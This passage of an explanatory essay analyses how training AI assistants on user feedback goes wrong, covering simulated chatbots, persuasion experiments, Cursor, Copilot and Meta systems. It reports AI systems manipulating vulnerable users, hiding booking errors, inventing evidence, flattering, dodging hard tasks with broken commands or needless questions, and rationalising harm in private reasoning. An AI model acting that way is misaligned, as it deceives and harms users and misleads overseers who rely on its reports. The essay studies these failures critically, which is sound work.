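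The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions didn't include notes about a vulnerable user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. In reply to a reader of the blog post, the researchers guessed that adding such notes would make the scores much worse. The tests didn't catch the booking chatbot either, because none of them involved a failed booking.

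Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable alternative. When the researchers gave it a private scratchpad and asked it to examine its motives, it occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. The training had rewarded only the replies, so the distorted reasoning was a side effect.

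### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data. It also produced the best therapy-talk scores in the table, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to filter the training data by having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones. This often reduced the harm, but it failed in two ways.

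In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. The blog post explains that the chatbot extrapolated from milder examples. Suppose replies range from 0 (firmly discouraging) to 5 (urging the user on), and the judge removes everything above 2. If users rate a 2 above a 1 and a 1 above a 0, the chatbot still learns from the remaining data that more encouragement is better, and no example shows it where to stop. Using the rejected conversations as negative examples should show it, but when the researchers tried this, no version of the filter performed clearly better than the others.

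In booking help, the judge caught lies about successful bookings but missed replies that hid system errors by leaving them out. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot trained without a filter invented the details of an available pass. The one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed. Telling the judge that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding one counted as deception helped little.

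A judge that is too weak to clean the training data may still be useful after release. In therapy conversations and on political questions, it could have blocked most of the harmful replies before users saw them, though it would have helped much less with the booking chatbot.

### Users built to be fooled

One objection is that the researchers made their simulated users vulnerable and then found that a chatbot could exploit them. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the design are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk on the chatbot's advice then enjoyed it. They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can arise, not how often it does, and that a small minority of gullible users is enough to produce it. They also list reasons why real feedback can reward harm. People like having their views confirmed, rate a reply before they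 see its consequences and can't see everything an assistant does. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

This reply is strongest for the booking setting, where users can make the mistake without being gullible, and weaker for therapy talk. The simulated vulnerable users rewarded encouragement consistently, and the notes described their weakness plainly. Real people are less predictable, and very few of them give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The experiment on favourite colours answers the objection about the notes' plain wording, but nobody has shown how inconsistent users' feedback could be before the effect disappeared.

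Some evidence comes from real people. In the flattery experiments described earlier, participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, and OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

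### Winning simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, avoided part of the objection because they did not design their audience to be gullible. They also used choices instead of ratings, which makes the reward more like a click. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people, based on character descriptions from an existing collection. The model then trained on the pitch that the majority preferred. In one version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated customers gave. El and Zou did the same with election campaign statements and social media posts about news articles.

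One study trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. The study then used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
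| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

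The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, corresponds to about 49 posts out of 1,024 instead of 17. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose from about 9 pitches to 13, but GPT-4o's count for the original model varied by four between repeated checks of the same pitches. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in the run that produced that gain. The election figures come from two different models.

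El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models again became more persuasive, but the side effects changed with the audience. On average, populist rhetoric rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, while election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% in the simulation and suggests that the simulated customers' preferences were realistic. But neither the real people nor the simulated customers could check the product. A customer who reads that a case is silicone and receives a plastic one may return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in this way. Customers click "buy" before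 they receive the product, so a reward based on those clicks would also fail to reflect whether the pitch was accurate.

### Changing the person who gives the reward

In these experiments the models mostly exploited tastes and blind spots that their users already had. A system could also raise its reward by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this case.

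Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards R(s, a) over situations s and actions a, with one fixed function R. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind θ, which the system's actions can change. A recommender system that learns from clicks receives each click from the person as he or she is at that moment, so it maximises approximately

R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + R_θₕ(sₕ, aₕ),

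where θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t and h is the number of steps.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for h steps earns

−100 + 100(h − 1) = 100(h − 2),

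which is positive for any h above 2. The best policy is to convert Bob, although he would have objected beforehand.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would fail if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned what he liked. The system would then keep showing them to him, with no reason to help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. The problem is hard partly because the same numbers could describe a good influence, such as a teacher who introduces Bob to a subject he initially finds dull.

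The argument applies whether the reward is a thumb or a click, as long as the system's actions affect later rewards and training takes those rewards into account. An assistant that trains on each click separately, as in a contextual bandit, gets no credit for the clicks that a user it has changed makes next month. Shortening the horizon this way removes the incentive to convert Bob, though Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

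The experiments have barely tested this long-term incentive. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns. When they tried training over longer ones, the process was unstable and the chatbot became no more harmful. The setting closest to Bob's case is advice on a risky act, where the chatbot's first reply changed what the user did and so how the user rated the second. We can be more confident that the short-term result carries over to clicks. If a false or flattering reply gets more clicks than an honest one, even if only from a recognisable group of users, training will favour it. The behaviours may differ, since people can click on something that annoys them but are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

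### Rewarding persuasion directly

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded one model directly for persuading another. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The first model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and the second acted as a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability after three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

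With a sceptical juror, who started with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt, training increased the average rise in that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for a prosecutor based on Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for one based on Qwen3-8B. The number of invented facts per trial rose from about one to more than six. After training against this juror, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, so an especially gullible juror doesn't explain the fabrication.

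Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind, so the prosecutor could do well without cheating. But honest and dishonest convictions earned the same reward, and training favoured whatever methods worked and were easy to find.

Wei and colleagues then compared several remedies. Explaining which tactics were forbidden, and training first on examples of honest persuasion, initially reduced dishonest and coercive tactics. Much of this benefit disappeared once the models trained for persuasion alone. They also taught the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence, because training had made it worse at spotting its own fabrications. It became almost perfect at recognising them but still used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

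A direct penalty worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that a judge model found. A tactic then increased the reward only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points, and the penalty for three kinds of tactic would cancel out the largest possible gain with the sceptical juror.

| Training with the penalty | Forbidden tactics, 4B / 8B | Change of mind achieved, 4B / 8B |
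|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Instructions and examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

Without the penalty, the change of mind grew by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so making the models more honest also made them less persuasive. Distorted facts were also harder to eliminate than threats and pressure, much as the booking chatbot's subtle discouragement continued after its lies had stopped.

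The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, found the tactics to penalise and counted them in the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tactics this model doesn't detect. A separate judge, or people checking a sample of the trials, could show how much.

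## Coding and advertising assistants in use

The reward for Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion model, includes a fixed penalty much like the one that made the simulated prosecutor more honest, but its feedback comes from real programmers. Jackson and colleagues explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one. This is the same as subtracting 0.25 for every suggestion shown and adding 1 for every one accepted, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%.

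A designer who wants a different threshold T can set the reward for acceptance to 1 − T and the reward for rejection to −T, because

p(1 − T) − (1 − p)T = p − T.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a programmer pauses 500 times. The pauses fall into five groups of 100, in which the best available suggestion has a 95%, 60%, 35%, 20% and 5% chance of acceptance, respectively.

| What the designer rewards | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
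|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for acceptance, no penalty | 500 | 215 | 285 | 43% |
| 0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection | 300 | 190 | 110 | 63% |
| 0.5 for acceptance, −0.5 for rejection | 200 | 155 | 45 | 78% |
| The acceptance rate alone | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

If a model is rewarded only for its acceptance rate, any suggestion with a below-average chance of being accepted lowers its score, so it does best by showing only suggestions that users are almost certain to accept. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, a post about a rival code editor, calls the result a "Captain Obvious" model that appears once an hour.

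Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.011).

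The main gain is therefore fewer interruptions. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers accepted 300 and rejected 700. The new one would show 790, of which they would accept 303 and reject 487. The total under the simplified reward would more than double, from 50 to 106, although programmers would get almost the same number of useful suggestions.

Withholding suggestions can't explain the whole result. Even if programmers would have rejected all 210 missing suggestions, withholding them would have raised the acceptance rate by only 27%. A realistic filter would also have withheld some suggestions that programmers would have accepted, making the increase smaller. The new model presumably wrote somewhat better suggestions too, unless the two models faced different users or tasks.

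The same multiplication is useful for GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. GitHub reports A/B test results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accepted.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
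|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Only the April release led developers to accept many more suggestions. The May release was a response to complaints that Copilot suggested too much. After the November release, developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions, but the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. With a starting acceptance rate of 30%, the November release was an improvement if the harm from interrupting a developer with a suggestion is more than about 5.5% of the benefit of an accepted one.

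Copilot's training reward came from a large reasoning model that graded each suggested edit against written criteria. GitHub used developers' reactions to decide which version to release, rather than as the training reward. But choosing among many versions by their reactions also optimises this proxy, though more weakly than training does. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer before one beat the May model. With that many attempts, a candidate may win partly by luck, and its measured gain will then overstate the real improvement.

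### What an interruption costs

The 25% threshold in Cursor's example is a product decision. To derive one, a designer would have to know what a suggestion costs the person who sees it. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried to measure this cost in time. In their reward, a suggestion of L characters earns (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts it and −αL − β otherwise. Here α is the time needed to read one character and β the time lost by looking away from one's typing, both as fractions of the time needed to write a character. The average reward is pL − αL − β, which is positive when

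p > α + β/L.

A long suggestion is worth showing at a lower chance of acceptance than a short one because it saves more typing. In simulations with rough estimates of the two costs, the best policy was to show a word when the language model was at least 30% confident in it.

Nine people then typed 42 assigned sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. When the researchers added these delays to the simulation, the best threshold fell to zero, which means always showing the top guess.

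Chitnis and colleagues point out that people don't like constant suggestions. They also cite an earlier study in which people often preferred to have suggestions even when these slowed them down. Time saved is therefore a poor measure of what users want, because it can overstate or understate how much they want suggestions.

The calculation also exaggerates the savings, because it combines delays measured on a keyboard with a writing time of 521 milliseconds per character from a much slower handwriting device. Even at 200 milliseconds per character, a five-letter word would need only about a 5% chance of acceptance to be worth showing. The larger problem for code is that the participants already knew which word they wanted, whereas a programmer who has to check five unfamiliar lines spends far more than 50 milliseconds doing so.

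People also differ in how much unwanted suggestions bother them. When Cognition interviewed users, some called a model "too aggressive" and others called the same model "not bold enough". GitHub received both complaints too. Cognition now lets users choose how aggressive the suggestions are. The equivalent in Cursor's scheme would be to let each user set T.

Cognition also stopped treating the acceptance rate as the goal. It kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code each suggestion saved the user from typing. The new model produced 54% more characters per prediction on average at the same acceptance rate.

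One early failure came from a preference for code that runs. When a user had just typed "def", which begins a function in Python, the model proposed deleting it because an incomplete function stops the file from running. A finished program should run, but code often can't run while a programmer is still typing it.

### Copilot's filter and the code that stays

Copilot originally used a separate filter to decide when to make a suggestion. According to *copilot internals* (2022), programmer Parth Thakkar's account of taking the Copilot extension apart, the filter was a small logistic regression that turned a weighted sum of 11 inputs into a probability. The inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. An opening bracket at the end of the text raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it, presumably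 because code that ends in a closing bracket is often complete.

If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't call the language model. This saves computing power, but the filter runs before there is a suggestion to evaluate, so it can't let through an unusually good one or hold back an unusually bad one. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score was meant to predict acceptance. They wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code, so they trained the suggestion model itself to sometimes suggest nothing.

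GitHub later gave the filter more information about developers' context and habits. According to GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding*, this raised the acceptance rate by 6%. Without knowing how the number of suggestions shown changed, it is unclear whether the suggestions improved or the filter just showed fewer of them.

A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the code was useful. People often accept a suggestion and then rewrite it, so Copilot checked accepted suggestions after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. *copilot internals* explains that each check compared the suggestion with the text around where it had been inserted. The suggestion counted as "still in code" if the number of word changes between the two was less than half the suggestion's length. For example, a ten-word suggestion would pass with four words replaced but not with six.

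GitHub writes that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including the number of characters that developers accept and keep. Suppose a 10-character suggestion has a 60% chance of acceptance and developers who accept it keep all of it, while a 100-character one has a 30% chance and developers who accept it keep half. The short one has the higher acceptance rate, but the long one leaves an average of 15 characters in the code, compared with 6.

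GitHub reports that a newer custom model achieved 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. But counting characters creates an incentive for padding, since a comment that explains an obvious line is harmless enough to leave in place. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning over-optimised for length and filled the code with comments, so the engineers added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Retained characters may not have been the cause, because GitHub's training reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, and the company doesn't say which part of it favoured the comments.

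Outside these companies, it is hard to test such rewards on real people. The code-completion plugin mentioned earlier is part of RLinf's open version of Cursor's training loop. RLinf didn't have enough users, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters scored 6.5. This shows that the training loop can raise a score when every completion receives one. The experiment didn't test whether real acceptances, which are a noisier signal, would lead to the same improvement.

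### Composer and its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits whole files and runs commands, so its users react to much larger pieces of work. Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 that the company trains it on real sessions as well as simulated ones because a simulation can reproduce the user's computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to reproduce.

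The engineers track whether Composer's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, which makes the five-hour training cycle possible. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error or baseline rates for these figures. Faster responses may have caused some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups, in which case the drop overstates how much the edits themselves improved.

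### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the trainers at first discarded examples containing such commands.

Suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and q is the chance of success. An honest attempt is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. In the policy gradient formula, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0, because neither changes the weights. A broken command, which gets the example discarded, is therefore a better choice than an honest attempt whenever q is below 50%.

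This threshold follows from the same formula as Tab's, with a reward and a penalty of equal size. Tab's designers deliberately let the model avoid a risky suggestion without penalty, and Composer's trainers created a similar option by accident. Many training algorithms measure each reward relative to the average, so a discarded example counts as an average result, which is still better than a probable failure.

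Composer didn't need a plan to learn to issue broken commands, although Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick. Every penalised failure makes real attempts at similar tasks a little less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, other outputs must become more likely, and nothing in the training made broken commands less likely again. The trainers fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. A real attempt then always scores at least as well on average as a broken command, because it might succeed.

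The other hack was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

One solution would be to subtract a small penalty, k, for each question. With the rewards above, asking is then better than attempting the task when 2q − 1 < −k, or q < (1 − k)/2. With no penalty, Composer would ask whenever its chance of success was below 50%, and with a penalty of 0.5 it would ask below 25%. But the right penalty depends on the request, because a question that prevents an hour of misdirected work is much more useful than one about the name of a variable.

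In this simple model, Composer stops asking more questions once it asks on every task below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues write that, in practice, a quirk of the reward kept the incentive from ever reversing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. They noticed the fall on a monitoring chart and changed the reward until the share was stable. They don't explain the quirk or the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Composer now asks at the right times or only about as often as before.

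### Hacks as bug reports

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real people who are trying to get work done will object. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve the training.

Their two examples support this only in part. Users were presumably annoyed when Composer issued a broken command instead of doing the task, but this couldn't correct the model because the trainers had discarded those sessions. In the other case, the engineers discovered the problem from a falling editing rate, and the post doesn't mention complaints. Both hacks let the model avoid bad scores, so people couldn't detect them from the reward and had to notice that a different number was wrong.

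Edits might even have persisted more often during the second hack. If Composer avoids risky edits, the ones it still makes are safer, and users are more likely to keep them. As with Tab's acceptance rate, the persistence rate is informative only alongside the number of edits.

Simulated training can produce such bug reports too. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version of Composer was trained in simulated Cursor sessions. It began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers caught this by monitoring the model's behaviour and added rewards as needed. They also penalised it for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Close monitoring therefore seems to matter at least as much as having real users.

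Another part of Composer 2's reward charges for effort, measured as a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns. The charge grows more slowly as the effort x increases. With one choice of settings it is

2(√(1 + x) − 1).

The first 3 units of effort then add 2 to the penalty, and so do the 21 units between 99 and 120. Cursor's reason is that users notice a delay more on an easy task than on a long one. A constant penalty per unit would also have penalized long tasks so heavily that giving up early might have earned more reward, creating another way to avoid difficult work.

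Jackson and colleagues claim that raising the reward improves the model "if our reward truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, but a designer still needs to establish the condition. Suppose Composer makes a failing test pass by deleting the check that failed. The edit persists, the user is pleased, and neither signal reveals the problem. The booking chatbot in the simulated experiments earned approval similarly, by hiding errors from its users. A hack prompts a bug report if it annoys people or changes something the company already measures. Otherwise it looks like an improvement until the code fails, perhaps months later, when nobody connects the failure with the session that caused it.

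Longer tasks could make this better or worse. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on them to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But the finished result is harder to check. By December 2026, SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build and rebuilt it around agents that work in parallel. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in this kind of work. If people can't keep up, more code will stay in place because nobody has read it.

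### Advertisements written for clicks

A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion usually has to deal with the result. In Meta's advertising tool, however, the reward comes from people who never use the assistant. An advertiser enters a text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five of them. Facebook users then see the advertisements and click or scroll past. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama on these clicks.

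The researchers began with old advertisements for which people had written several versions. They paired versions that had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in the main text, and they counted the version with the higher click rate as the better text. Each version had been shown at least 2,000 times. They trained a reward model on about 7 million such pairs, using the same logistic comparison described earlier for clicked and skipped search results. A simpler model that predicted click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

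On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from random variation in the click counts. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and are displayed 2,000 times each, the better one will get the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time. Meta's system also kept adjusting which version it showed as results came in. If it showed one version to more receptive people, part of the difference in clicks would reflect the audience rather than the text.

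Training then maximised the reward model's score minus penalties for KL divergence and length. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. After enough steps, the text became repetitive or irrelevant even though the score was still rising, so they chose an earlier version using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. The second model can expose errors that come from a particular sample of advertisements, but not a general tendency to reward clickbait, because it was also trained on clicks.

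The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to an older model trained to imitate selected examples. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | About 3.1% | About 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

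The click rate probably rose, but the size of the gain is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues take the increase in variations as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The increase may also explain part of the gain in clicks. Meta's system favours the best-performing versions, so advertisers who supply more versions may get more clicks even if the average text is no better.

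AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results, all for text written by people. Nobody had clicked on anything AdLlama wrote until the test began, so Meta, unlike Cursor, had no on-policy data for correcting the reward model where AdLlama's writing differed from the human examples.

Clicks are also not what most advertisers ultimately want. Jiang and colleagues describe the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose 3.3% of viewers click on one text and 2% of those buy something, while 3.1% click on another and 2.5% of those buy. Per 10,000 viewers, the first text leads to about 7 purchases and the second to about 8. The first text would still earn the higher reward, and an advertiser who pays for each click would also pay more for it.

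The test didn't measure whether the advertisements were accurate. In the simulated sales contests described earlier, training models to win customers' choices slightly increased misrepresentation. Advertisers can reject a false claim before it runs and have a reputation to protect, but they also benefit from some exaggeration.

AdLlama's reward also ignored which suggestions advertisers chose. Jiang and colleagues propose multiplying a text's click rate by the probability that an advertiser will select it. A text with a 3.3% click rate and a 20% chance of selection would score 0.66%, while one with a 3.1% click rate and a 40% chance would score 1.24%. The reward would then reflect the choices of advertisers, who are the assistant's actual users, but it would still count a click as a success even if the Facebook user who clicked was disappointed.

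## Chat assistants in use

Meta has trained its chat assistants on users' reactions. Han and colleagues used the hearts that users can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot.

### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a reaction that predicted whether new users would stay, meaning they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot on that first day, they found that users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds.

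The link between hearts and retention is weak. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that just under 32% do. A difference of 10 percentage points is also very large for a reaction that appears on about 0.1% of messages. Cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting users to give more hearts would not make them stay.

To turn hearts into a reward, Han and colleagues trained a classifier built on Llama3-8B. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and the latest reply as input, and estimates the probability that the user will give a heart. A random million replies would contain about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in their million training examples to 10%, which multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111. The classifier's probabilities are therefore much too high for ordinary traffic, but its ranking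 of replies is unaffected.

In 85% of pairs, the classifier scored the reply with a heart above the one without. The two replies came from different conversations, so it may have done this partly by recognising grateful users. Han and colleagues examined this problem with a public dataset in which annotators had compared two replies to the same request. When they kept only one reply from each pair, accuracy fell by just 3%. But they chose which reply to keep at random, so the request could not help predict whether that reply was the better or the worse one. In Meta's logs, a user message such as "thank you so much" is a strong sign that the next reply will get a heart.

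More convincing evidence comes from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, whose average scores on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained on the score, so this evidence could not show what would happen when a model was.

### More hearts, less help

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from expert annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

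| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version's 9.7% increase is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to the versions and some users give hearts far more freely than others, so the true uncertainty is larger. If the calculation accounted for this, the 28% increase would probably still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

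Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful. By the logistic formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers also found the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

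### Learning to say goodbye

People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished the user a fantastic day and repeatedly said "Bye!" Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

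The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If they still doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone, so removing every needless "bye" would leave a model that had mostly learned to sound nicer. Some users may value the nicer tone, but it does not by itself make an answer better.

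The helpfulness reward did not prevent this behaviour because the researchers gave each reward its own set of prompts. On the prompts reserved for hearts, a needless farewell lost no points for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest maximising the heart score only among replies with high helpfulness scores. Suppose a farewell has a 0.4% chance of a heart and a helpfulness score of 0.2, while a proper answer has a 0.2% chance and a score of 1.5. A minimum helpfulness of 1 would exclude the farewell however likely it was to earn a heart, whereas a weighted sum would favour the farewell if the weight on hearts were large enough.

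The same approach might protect refusals. The classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom like, and filtering the training data barely helped. Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate, but violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

Meta chose to train on hearts because they are linked with retention. The published results of the live test show that this training produced more hearts, but they don't include retention.

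### Characters built for engagement

Meta's second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 versions of the underlying model. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight of them, each for seven days against the version then in use.

The tests measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, averaged over users who engaged at least once. Depth can rise because light users leave. If 50 people send 4 messages a week and another 50 send 20, the average is 12. If the first 50 leave, depth rises to 20, although the company has lost half its users and a sixth of its messages. Breadth would fall, so the two measures are useful only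 together.

The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Only the classifiers for replying within ten minutes and for thumbs-up were reliable. Meta generated several replies to a prompt, used these two classifiers to help choose the best, and trained the model to imitate it. The paper gives four reasons why Meta found the classifiers unfit to serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

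| Bias | What happens in the logs | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reactions | Users ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer | To favour long answers over questions |
| Reactions at the end | Users give a thumbs-up as they say thanks or good night | To favour flattery and farewells |
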